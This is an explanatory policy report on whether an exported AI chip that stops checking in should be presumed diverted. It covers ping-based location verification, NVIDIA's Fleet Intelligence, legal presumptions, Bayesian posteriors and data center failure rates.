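# Whether an AI chip that stops reporting should be presumed diverted

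## How an AI chip checks in and what its silence can mean

AI chips are the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known designer is the American company NVIDIA. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would also require verifying where exported chips are. Under such a scheme, a chip or software on its server regularly sends a signed message, called a check-in, showing that the chip is present and roughly where it is. A chip is silent if it has not checked in for longer than the rule allows.

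A chip that stops reporting may have been diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that its export authorization does not cover. It may also have burned out. A regulator needs a default assumption until the cause is known, but no published study measures how often silent AI chips turn out to be diverted.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, dates the restrictions on China and other countries of concern to 2022. According to Capacity's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*, the Commerce Department's reasoning starts from AI being a dual-use technology, useful to armies as well as businesses. Newsday reported that new rules in January 2026 opened the way for Chinese buyers to get NVIDIA's H200 chip, on condition that a third party reviews the chips before export and that nobody uses them for military purposes. An authorization can therefore limit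 who uses a chip and for what purpose, as well as where the chip is located.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers all this, rarely deals with a simple sale from maker to user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, points out that factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips that American companies sell abroad. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that switches it on. Someone could divert the chip at each handover, and several handovers happen before any check-in software is running.

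### One check-in, step by step

CSET's researchers reviewed several ways of locating chips, from physical inspection to satellite positioning. The one that suits frequent automatic checks best is ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signal's round trip. In a simple version, one check-in runs like this:

1. A trusted server at a known address generates a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
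2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
3. The signed reply comes back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.
5. It writes a record with the chip's identity, the time, the result of the signature check and the distance bound.

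In the fourth step, the chip's maximum distance from the server is *d* = *vT*/2, where *T* is the round-trip time and *v* is the fastest speed at which a signal can travel. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber and 300 in a vacuum. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 6 milliseconds from a chip licensed for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The chip is within 600 kilometers if the signal went by fiber, and within 900 even if it traveled at the vacuum speed. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

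The regulator learns much less from a slow reply. A 40-millisecond round trip over fiber shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometers of the server, a circle that includes both Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, and a congested network could cause the same delay for a chip across the street. The time the chip spends computing its signature also increases the estimated maximum distance. Measuring from several servers narrows the chip's location to the area where their circles overlap, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing CSET's figure second-hand, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That accuracy, equivalent to roughly a third of a millisecond of round-trip time over fiber, is too coarse to distinguish two data centers in the same industrial park.

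Even when a chip replies perfectly, the timing of its reply can't show who is using it. A chip can sit in its licensed rack in Malaysia while a customer in China rents it over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this kind of remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. BIS responded in November 2026 with rules on remote access. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the rules also require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

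Replies can also be faked. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can have a machine near the trusted server answer in its place. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. A regulator who treats silence as suspicious should not make the opposite mistake of assuming that every chip that replies is where it should be.

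### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a check-in scheme in use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which began as a maintenance tool. When NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, the company described it as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their GPUs, and said the GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The reports come from a program on the server, which NVIDIA calls the agent, and the chip itself transmits nothing. A chip moved to a server without the agent will therefore work normally but never report again.

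The agent collects data on power draw, temperature, utilization, memory, errors and the links between chips, and streams them to a service that NVIDIA runs. It has read-only access, so it cannot change how the machine works. NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The release also included attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and state. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. A separate NVIDIA service then compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand.

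Attestation works only on the newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Chips from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H200, can run the agent but cannot attest through it, as NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide confirms. The same is true of Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list as later additions to the service. Reports from all these chips rely on what the host software sends, without a signature from the chip.

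Attestation also establishes what a chip is, which is different from establishing where it is. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software can indicate the country where a chip is operating. The release notes mention a location field but don't explain how the service fills it. According to NVIDIA's installation documents, the operator can set a related label, the "compute zone", when enrolling a machine and change it later. A regulator would want to know whether the location in an audit report is one the operator entered.

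On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence, which had been purely optional, for "non-US Neocloud providers" (companies outside the United States that rent out GPU capacity), so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA said that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the company will keep checking customer sites after shipment. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers in that region must enroll to become official NVIDIA partners. Stanciuc (2026), also citing Bloomberg, notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the overhaul departs from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a seller with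 its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped get sales approved.

The announcement gives no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for a provider that declines, and Voltgrid News adds that it leaves open whether BIS will see any data outside audits. The 100,000 figure comes without a total for exported chips, so nobody outside the company can say what share it represents. The announcement names only neoclouds, so a university or a bank that buys its own servers appears to fall outside it. NVIDIA has not said what happens when an enrolled chip stops reporting.

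Each software agent regularly sends a signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. When the heartbeats stop, the service marks the machine offline, and the "last seen" field in its data interface shows when the service first detected the loss. Customers can choose to have long-offline machines removed from the list automatically, but this option is off by default. NVIDIA keeps an audit trail of the removals and still shows the machines in inventory reports, which customers can request as signed documents. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default data retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. This design is sensible for a maintenance tool, but it has a weakness as an enforcement record because the company under suspicion controls several of the settings, and neither the guide nor the release notes mention any automatic notice to BIS.

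### Four kinds of silence

"The chip stopped reporting" covers at least four situations, and they leave different traces.

A chip may be silent because it was never activated. A machine appears in Fleet Intelligence only after the operator has installed the agent, created an enrollment token and run a command. Until then the service has no entry for the machine and can't register a missed heartbeat. Someone has to compare sales records with enrollments to find chips that were sold but never enrolled, and the rule has to set a deadline for the first check-in. A chip that misses the deadline may still be in a crate because its building has no power yet, or it may have been diverted somewhere along a chain of resellers. Software faults can also prevent the first check-in. NVIDIA fixed one bug in which a single GPU that the driver tools couldn't detect kept a whole multi-GPU server from sending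 its initial inventory.

A **stopped** chip reported normally and then went silent. The hardware may have failed, the owner may have retired the machine, or an administrator may have rebuilt the server without reinstalling the agent. Someone may also have removed the agent on purpose, which takes one command. The record up to the last heartbeat shows that the chip arrived and gives investigators a date and a server to start from.

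A chip is **reachable but refusing** when its server is alive on the network but no valid signed reply about the chip comes back. This looks like defiance but may have a technical cause. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page warns that a firewall may block pings to a machine whose other connections work, and the release notes include an error label for cases where a protocol that attestation needs is unavailable. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* document, the agent can keep reporting on the rest of the server if the GPU monitoring component fails. A heartbeat therefore proves that the server is live, but the record has a separate entry for whether the GPU is still inside, and a badly drafted rule could fail to distinguish the two. This kind of silence is the easiest for an honest operator to fix, since the machine is running and someone can log in to it.

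A power failure or a cut cable will make every machine at one address stop reporting at once. So will a single new firewall rule, because all the agents need to reach the same NVIDIA service. An operator who loads an entire hall of servers onto trucks produces the same record. Five thousand chips that stop reporting in the same minute probably have one cause, so they should not be counted as five thousand separate signs of smuggling. A fault in NVIDIA's own service could silence many sites together, so a fair record also has to log the service's downtime.

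A report from the wrong place is positive evidence that a chip has moved, so it belongs in none of these groups. Suppose a trusted server in Taipei gets a valid reply within 9 milliseconds from the chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur. Even if the signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 1,350 kilometers of Taipei, and Kuala Lumpur is more than 3,000 kilometers away. Unless someone has copied the key, the chip has moved, and BIS can act on that evidence without a presumption. The slow reply described earlier falls in between, because it shows that the chip is present but doesn't confirm its location. A rule should say whether such a reply counts as a check-in.

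### What "presumed diverted" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a provider in Malaysia holds a license for a single site, and one of its chips last checked in on 1 March. The rule allows a grace period of thirty days to restore contact or explain the silence. The provider tells BIS that the board failed and that a technician sent it to the server maker for repair. It encloses a courier's receipt, but the server maker has no record of the parcel.

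In its mildest form, "presumed diverted" means the provider has a duty to explain, which lawyers call a burden of production. If the provider offers no evidence, BIS may treat diversion as established. Once the provider produces some evidence, such as a receipt, BIS has to prove diversion as it would in any other case. Presumptions ordinarily work this way in American federal civil trials, where Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence shifts only the burden of production unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

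A harsher version requires the provider to prove its innocence. The provider then carries the burden of persuasion, meaning it must convince the decision-maker and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Both versions are rebuttable presumptions, because each treats diversion as a fact only until the provider brings enough evidence against it, but the harsher version requires more evidence.

The harshest version is a finding of violation on the thirty-first day, after which the receipt can at most reduce the penalty. The law could declare the chip diverted whatever the evidence, or it could make the failure to report an offense in itself, without deciding where the chip went. These two rules are easy to confuse, but the second is much easier to defend. It is like fining a driver for a missing license plate, which doesn't require concluding that the car is stolen.

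The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Civil cases usually require that a fact be more likely than not, which means a probability above one half. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, though courts attach no official number to it, and criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the official weighing the Malaysian case thinks it 60 percent likely that the chip went for repair and 40 percent likely that someone diverted it.

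| Rule | Provider sends nothing | Provider sends the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain; BIS must then show diversion is more likely than not | BIS wins | Provider wins |
| Duty to prove innocence, more likely than not | BIS wins | Provider wins |
| Duty to prove innocence, clear and convincing | BIS wins | BIS wins |
| Finding of violation | BIS wins | BIS wins |

The third row should concern a drafter, because the provider loses there even though its story is probably true. The first two rows give the same result only because the provider's story is 60 percent likely, which is more than half. If the official thought the two stories equally likely, the provider would win under the duty to explain and lose under the duty to prove innocence.

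The proof required should probably also depend on what the presumption lets BIS do. A presumption might only trigger an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and with the right people. It might instead let BIS block the provider's next shipment or help it justify a fine.

Finally, the rule has to specify who must explain why a chip isn't reporting. If the chip stopped reporting, the operator has the repair log and NVIDIA has the record of its heartbeats. If the chip was never activated, the last company with any record of it may be a distributor that sold it months ago and cannot find out where it went.

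## What silence proves according to probability theory

How harshly a rule should treat silence depends partly on what share of silent chips have been diverted. Probability theory provides a way to calculate that share from three other rates: how common diversion is, how often diverted chips go silent, and how often lawful chips do. Nobody has measured all three for exported AI chips, so the chip figures that follow are illustrative.

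### From a prior to a posterior

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, a result about how evidence should change a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to apply probability to trials, gives a convenient version:

*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

The prior is the probability of diversion before considering the silence, and the posterior is the probability after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely silence is from a diverted chip than from a lawful one. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98.

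Suppose smugglers divert 2 percent of the chips licensed to a region in a year, and that 80 percent of diverted chips and 1 percent of lawful chips fall silent for thirty days or more. The likelihood ratio is then 80. Multiplying the prior odds of 2/98 by 80 gives posterior odds of about 1.63 to 1, so the probability that a silent chip was diverted is 1.63/2.63, or about 62 percent.

Counting chips gives the same answer and makes it easier to separate the lawful causes. Out of 10,000 chips, smugglers divert 200, and 160 of those fall silent. Of the 9,800 lawful chips, 98 fall silent. Some of these 98 have failed. Others are working, but an operator has deliberately disconnected them, perhaps because a customer objected to sending data about its machines to NVIDIA. If the split is 70 and 28, the regulator faces this mixture:

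| Cause of the silence | Silent chips out of 10,000 | Share of silent chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful failure | 70 | 27% |
| Lawful but deliberate disconnection | 28 | 11% |
| Diversion | 160 | 62% |

Disconnecting a chip might break a reporting rule, but a disconnected chip counts as lawful here because it is still where it should be. A regulator who forgot about disconnection would compare 160 diversions with 70 failures and put the probability of diversion at 70 percent. The odds between two explanations yield a probability only if there is no third explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with murder and natural death in the case of Sally Clark, a British mother whose conviction for murdering her two infant sons was overturned on appeal.

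The probability that a silent chip was diverted depends partly on how likely diversion was before the silence. Ignoring this, and concluding that a chip silent for thirty days is 99 percent likely to be diverted because only 1 percent of lawful chips stay silent that long, is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, blood from a crime scene matches a defendant, and 5 percent of unrelated people would match it too. If the defendant had a 1 percent probability of being the source before the test, the match raises it to about 17 percent, not 95. Silence is still evidence of diversion, and in the chip example it raised the probability from 2 percent to 62. Defense lawyers would commit the opposite fallacy if they argued that one more silent chip means nothing because 10,000 in a fleet of a million lawful chips will go silent anyway.

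The result is sensitive to the inputs, as a few alternatives show:

| Prior | One day of silence (10% of lawful chips, 85% of diverted) | Thirty days (5% of lawful, 80% of diverted) | Thirty days (1% of lawful, 80% of diverted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 7% | 29% |
| 2% | 15% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 49% | 64% | 90% |

In the middle row, the posterior probability that a chip silent for thirty days has been diverted drops from 62 percent to 25 percent if five in a hundred lawful chips lose contact for that long, instead of one. With that small difference in how well data centers run, diverted chips go from a majority of the silent chips to a minority. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 percent of GPUs a year, but broken hardware is only one of the lawful causes of silence.

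The prior matters just as much, unless the evidence is so strong that the prior hardly affects the conclusion. In a Minnesota paternity case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes, so the probability of paternity exceeded 90 percent for any prior above roughly 0.8 percent. For a silence with a likelihood ratio of 80, the prior must be just over 10 percent for the probability of diversion to reach 90 percent. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but to derive a prior from it, a regulator would also need to know how many chips were exported in comparable circumstances.

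Smugglers can also weaken the evidence by faking replies. Avellar and Grunewald mention that an adversary could use fast private fiber links to shorten a signal's round trip, or take control of the trusted servers. If such methods kept 80 percent of diverted chips reporting, the probability that a chip silent for thirty days had been diverted would fall from 62 percent to 29 percent. BIS would then find 40 diverted chips among the silent ones, and the other 160 would appear not to have been diverted.

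### Why the length of the silence matters

Operators repair most faults, whereas a smuggler has a strong reason to keep a diverted chip from reporting again. In the example, 10 percent of lawful chips lose contact for at least a day, but only 1 percent do so for at least thirty days. Among diverted chips, the share falls only from 85 percent to 80. Extending the silence from one day to thirty therefore raises the likelihood ratio from 8.5 to 80, and the posterior probability of diversion from 15 percent to 62.

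Waiting longer eventually stops helping, because some lawful chips burn out or their owners scrap them. Suppose half of the lawful chips that are silent at thirty days never report again, and none of the silent diverted chips do either. The likelihood ratio can then never pass 160, and the posterior probability of diversion levels off at about 77 percent however long BIS waits.

Engineers who monitor computers by heartbeat have worked on a similar problem for decades. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, start from the fact that when messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can distinguish a crashed program from a very slow one. Their detector therefore gives a suspicion level that rises with the length of the silence, instead of a verdict. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the documentation for a current software toolkit that uses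 the method, gives the formula as

φ = −log₁₀(1 − *F*(*t*))

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and *F*(*t*) is the estimated probability that a working program's next heartbeat would have arrived by then. If only 1 percent of gaps last this long, φ is 2, and if 0.1 percent do, φ is 3. The detector keeps re-estimating *F* from recent heartbeats, so a given gap raises less suspicion on an unreliable network. Hayashibara and colleagues tried it for a week on a link between Japan and Switzerland, with nearly 6 million heartbeats, and it did as well as adaptive detectors that only answer yes or no.

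A regulator could borrow the idea of adjusting for local conditions, since a month without contact means less in a region with long power cuts. But φ measures only how unusual the silence would be for a working system. In the main example, it would be 2 whether the prior was half a percent or 10 percent. It would also keep rising for a burned-out chip still in its licensed rack, because the detector is designed to detect that a system has stopped, not why.

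### A hundred chips going dark together

The likelihood ratios of two silent chips can be multiplied only if the silences are independent, meaning that, among lawful chips and among diverted ones, learning that one is silent does not change the probability that the other is. If each silence has a ratio of 80, two independent silences have a ratio of 80 × 80, or 6,400, which would take the posterior above 99 percent. Silences caused by a shared power failure are not independent.

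Courts have made this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a Los Angeles prosecutor in the 1960s multiplied the frequencies of a beard, a mustache, a blond ponytail and other features to argue that only one couple in 12 million would match two robbers' description. The jury convicted, but the California Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because men with beards often have mustaches. At Clark's trial, a pediatrician squared the 1-in-8,543 chance of a single sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two, even though shared genes or surroundings may put both children in a family at risk.

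The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, raised the same question about two silent transmitters. Each of the plane's two recorders carried a beacon designed to emit sound under water. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) reports the analysis that French investigators later requested to estimate where the wreck lay. The analysts had to decide how far the silence ruled out the areas the ships had covered.

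The team assumed that each of the two beacons had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash and that the ships had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working one within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 percent chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons sat so close together that they would survive or fail as a pair, the chance was 72 percent. The team gave the second assumption three times the weight of the first and used the weighted average, 77 percent.

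Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, in an area the ships had thoroughly covered. The beacon they recovered gave no signal even with a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that a search treating the silent area as already ruled out would never have found the plane. Stone repeats in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the team would have done better to estimate the beacons' failure and the wreck's position jointly. A regulator can do the same by giving failure of the reporting system its own probability, which rises when many chips at one address go quiet in the same minute.

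For a hall of a hundred chips, BIS should ask how often a lawful hall stops reporting entirely for a month, and how often an emptied one does. If the rates are again 1 percent and 80 percent, with a 2 percent prior, the posterior is 62 percent, the same as for one chip. But the potential loss is a hundred times larger, which is a good reason to inspect the hall sooner. If a hundred chips instead stop reporting on different dates, their silences are closer to independent, but a provider with 10,000 lawful chips should expect about a hundred such silences a year.

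### Explanations and neighboring chips

In the hypothetical Malaysian case, the provider answered BIS with a courier's receipt for a failed board. Suppose four in five honest providers could produce such a receipt and one in five diverters could produce a false one. Of the 258 silent chips in the main example, about 78 lawful ones and 32 diverted ones would then come with a receipt. A receipt would therefore lower the probability of diversion from 62 percent to 29 percent, and the lack of one would raise it to 87 percent. Failure to explain is thus evidence of diversion, but its strength depends on how reliably honest companies keep records. For a small university lab that throws its receipts away, the 87 percent estimate would be too high.

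Stronger documents change the estimate more. If only one diverter in fifty could obtain confirmation from the server maker, and four in five honest providers could, confirmation would lower the posterior probability of diversion to about 4 percent. In the Malaysian case, the server maker had no record of the parcel, which raises the probability of diversion.

A report from a neighboring chip in the same server is harder to interpret, because it can count for or against the provider depending on how smugglers in that market work. It shows that the power and the network are working, which eliminates many innocent explanations, but it also shows that nobody has taken the whole server. Suppose the neighbor would still be reporting in 38 of the 98 lawful cases. If smugglers usually take entire servers, so that the neighbor keeps reporting in only 16 of the 160 diversions, its report lowers the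 posterior probability of diversion to 30 percent. If they pull out single boards half the time, so that the neighbor keeps reporting in 80 of the diversions, its report raises the posterior to 68 percent.

The best evidence is often the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick exported chips at random by serial number and have their users ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The same request would work for a chip that stops reporting, because its user could still ship a burned-out board but would find it hard to retrieve a diverted one in two days. Embassy staff would have to check for replicas and switched serial numbers, both of which Avellar and Grunewald anticipate.

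### When the probability is high enough to act

Whether 62 percent is enough depends on what BIS intends to do and on what each possible mistake would cost. Let *p* be the posterior, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed diversion. If BIS accuses the provider, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it lets the matter drop, the expected cost is *pM*. Accusing is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

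*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed diversion is nine times as bad as a false accusation, BIS should act when the probability of diversion is above 10 percent. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed diversion, it should act only above 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the usual reading of "more likely than not." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the criminal standard of proof in the same way, and doctors use an equivalent formula to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treatment as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the harm of treating someone who is well.

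A 62 percent probability of diversion can therefore be high enough to justify one action but too low to justify another. Answering a letter that asks where the chip is takes an honest provider an afternoon, so a threshold near 10 percent is reasonable for sending one. A large fine or a ban on further purchases could ruin an honest company, so a threshold near 90 percent is easier to defend for those penalties. If BIS fined the provider of every silent chip in the main example, 98 of the 258 fines would be for chips that had not been diverted.

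The formula applies when BIS must either act or do nothing, but usually it can also investigate. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for decisions of this kind. Below the lower one a doctor does nothing, above the upper one the doctor treats immediately, and in between the doctor orders a test. Suppose a missed diversion counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful penalty as a loss of 9, and an end-use check that reliably settles the question as a loss of 0.3. The check is better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds 0.3/1, or 30 percent. It is better than an immediate penalty when (1 − *p*) × 9 exceeds 0.3, or when *p* is below about 97 percent. Even the 90 percent posterior in the earlier table falls inside that range. If officials can get to the building, it is very hard to justify penalizing a provider on silence alone. A check that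 smugglers could fool would be less useful, so the range would be narrower.

Information is useful for a decision only if it could change the decision. A volume from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of heart disease at 98 percent if the result is abnormal and 76 percent if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 76 percent has no reason to order the test. The courier's receipt moves the posterior to either 29 or 87 percent. That helps BIS decide whether to visit, because the threshold for a visit is 30 percent. It can't change the decision on a penalty with a 90 percent threshold, because both figures are below that.

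Several designs already raise the response in steps. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a program that distributes work to other computers stops sending new jobs to a silent one at a low level of suspicion, reassigns its unfinished jobs at a moderate level, and removes it from the list only at a high level. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar steps for chips, starting with delay measurements, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong, and enforcement only after someone has confirmed a violation. *5G CATS* (2026) instead proposes adding a dedicated security chip that verifies location over mobile networks. It criticizes existing schemes for leaving enforcement to exporters, regulators and inspectors, and builds enforcement into the hardware. Under the cost model, such an automatic response needs either a very high posterior or a sanction mild enough that an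 honest owner can easily reverse it.

Any numerical threshold will seem arbitrary, since a provider could lose at a 91 percent probability of diversion but not at 89 percent. Lewis Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replies in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) that verdicts under a standard expressed in words, such as reasonable doubt, also depend on small differences in the evidence, and that a number only makes the cut-off visible.

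### Can a probability alone establish a violation?

Suppose officials cannot visit and the law requires only that diversion be more likely than not. With a 62 percent probability of diversion, BIS would win on silence alone. Many philosophers and lawyers think nobody should lose a case that way, even when the arithmetic is correct. The conflict between this intuition and the ordinary standards of proof is called the proof paradox.

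In one standard example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. Each spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it would be odd for the organizers to win a lawsuit against one of them on that basis. They could win against every other spectator in the same way, including the 499 who paid. The providers of the 258 silent chips are in a similar position. If silence is enough evidence against one of them, it is enough against all of them, including the providers of the 98 lawful chips.

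Another example, Blue Bus, shows where the comparison fails. A bus injures a pedestrian, nobody sees its color, and one company runs 75 or 80 percent of the buses in town, depending on the account. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) points out that the usual version gives no false-positive rate, so nobody can calculate how strong the evidence is. The company's market share would be the same whichever company's bus caused the injury. Silence, by contrast, is a fact about the particular chip, and it is much more common among diverted chips than lawful ones.

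That difference matters for one of the main explanations of the paradox, which relies on a requirement called sensitivity. *Recent work on the proof paradox* (Ross, 2020) describes this as the requirement that a court rely only on evidence that would probably have been different if the accused had done nothing wrong. The evidence in Blue Bus fails this test, but a chip's silence mostly passes, because the chip would very likely still be reporting if nobody had diverted it.

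The prior is harder to justify. After the same thirty days of silence, the posterior is 90 percent for a provider in a region with a 10 percent prior and 29 percent for one in a region with a 0.5 percent prior. The difference comes entirely from what other companies have done. Ross quotes the legal scholar David Wasserman's older complaint that bare statistics ignore a defendant's capacity "to diverge from his associates or from his past." A practical difficulty is the reference class problem. The same provider might be a Malaysian cloud company, a first-time buyer and a firm with clean audits, and each class would give a different prior. Critics reply, correctly, that judging a witness involves the same choice of class, but a regulator that writes a regional prior into a rule makes that choice for thousands of companies at once.

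The philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different test, also surveyed by Ross, under which evidence properly supports a verdict if the verdict's being false would require a special explanation. No special explanation is needed if another company's bus hit the pedestrian, or if a lawful chip is silent for one day. One is arguably needed if a lawful chip has been silent for a month and its owner has received a letter from BIS but hasn't accounted for the silence. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, argues that even merely statistical evidence can sometimes meet Smith's test.

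Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, proposes that courts convict only when it is rational to believe in guilt, using a theory on which rational belief must be stable. The 62 percent figure is not stable, since a single confirmed repair record could reduce it to 4 percent. The usual objection to requiring stability, that new evidence could overturn almost any verdict, has less force for silent chips because the evidence that would do so is specific and can be requested by email.

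Other writers defend statistical verdicts. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* argues that all evidence is probabilistic and that eyewitnesses also make mistakes. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross argues that refusing to act on statistics can do a serious injustice to the injured party. British courts have held employers liable for asbestos-related disease on evidence about risk, even though no worker could show which employer's asbestos caused the disease. Some American courts have divided liability among drug manufacturers by market share. *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (2020), also by Ross, adds that refusal becomes harder to defend as different kinds of statistical evidence accumulate. In the chip example, a missing repair record raises the posterior probability of diversion from 62 percent to 87 percent. If the chip's supply chain also included an unverified reseller, and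 such resellers were independently five times as common among diverted chips as among others, the probability would rise to 97 percent.

The asbestos and drug cases are a weak precedent for BIS because those courts accepted statistics where better evidence was unavailable, while a provider can usually show an official the chip.

Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, would replace the probability threshold with a comparison. As Ross states the rule, the claimant wins if the evidence is more probable under the claimant's account than under the defendant's. This deals with Blue Bus, where the market share fits both accounts equally well, but it would be far too generous to BIS. One day of silence is 8.5 times as probable for a diverted chip as for one that hasn't been diverted, so BIS would win even though the posterior probability of diversion is only 15 percent.

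The most useful reply for a regulator is that a party should not win on statistics when it has failed to bring evidence one would reasonably expect to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this idea to the legal scholars David Kaye and Dale Nance. On that view, BIS should lose if it could have sent an inspector but relied on a percentage instead. A provider that keeps repair logs and won't show them is in a much weaker position, because it created the gap in the evidence.

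## How often lawful chips fall silent in data center records

How strongly a thirty-day silence suggests diversion depends heavily on what share of lawful chips go silent for that long, and no operator has published that share. Operators do publish failure records, because one broken chip can halt the training of a large AI model on thousands of others. Those records give some idea of how often chips break, how long repairs take and how many chips go offline together.

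### What stops a training run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known count. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and the job stopped 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops for work such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 stops, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. At that rate, there would be between 17 and 18 unexpected stops a year for every 100 GPUs.

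Meta has since lowered its interruption rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with nearly 4 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. At 100,000 GPUs, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, so fewer than one GPU in a thousand would fail on a given day.

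### Stopped jobs and missed check-ins

All these figures count interrupted jobs. GPUs in a training run exchange results at every step, so one failed process can stop the whole run while every server stays switched on and connected. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that require a reset, repair or replacement from failures after which the job can restart on the same hardware. It cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In another study, on 256 GPUs, restarting the processes could resolve 73 percent. During failures of this kind, a check-in program on the servers would most likely have kept reporting. The two percentages are too far apart for a regulator to discount every published failure rate by either one.

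Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures over 55 days among 504 of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Lablup, a Korean company whose software manages GPU clusters, relied mainly on the error codes that NVIDIA's driver writes to the server's log. These codes allow a finer sorting of failures, because each has its own remedy. After a contained memory error, restarting the program is enough. After an error on the links between GPUs, someone has to reset the GPU. If a GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning that its server can no longer reach it, the whole server needs a reboot.

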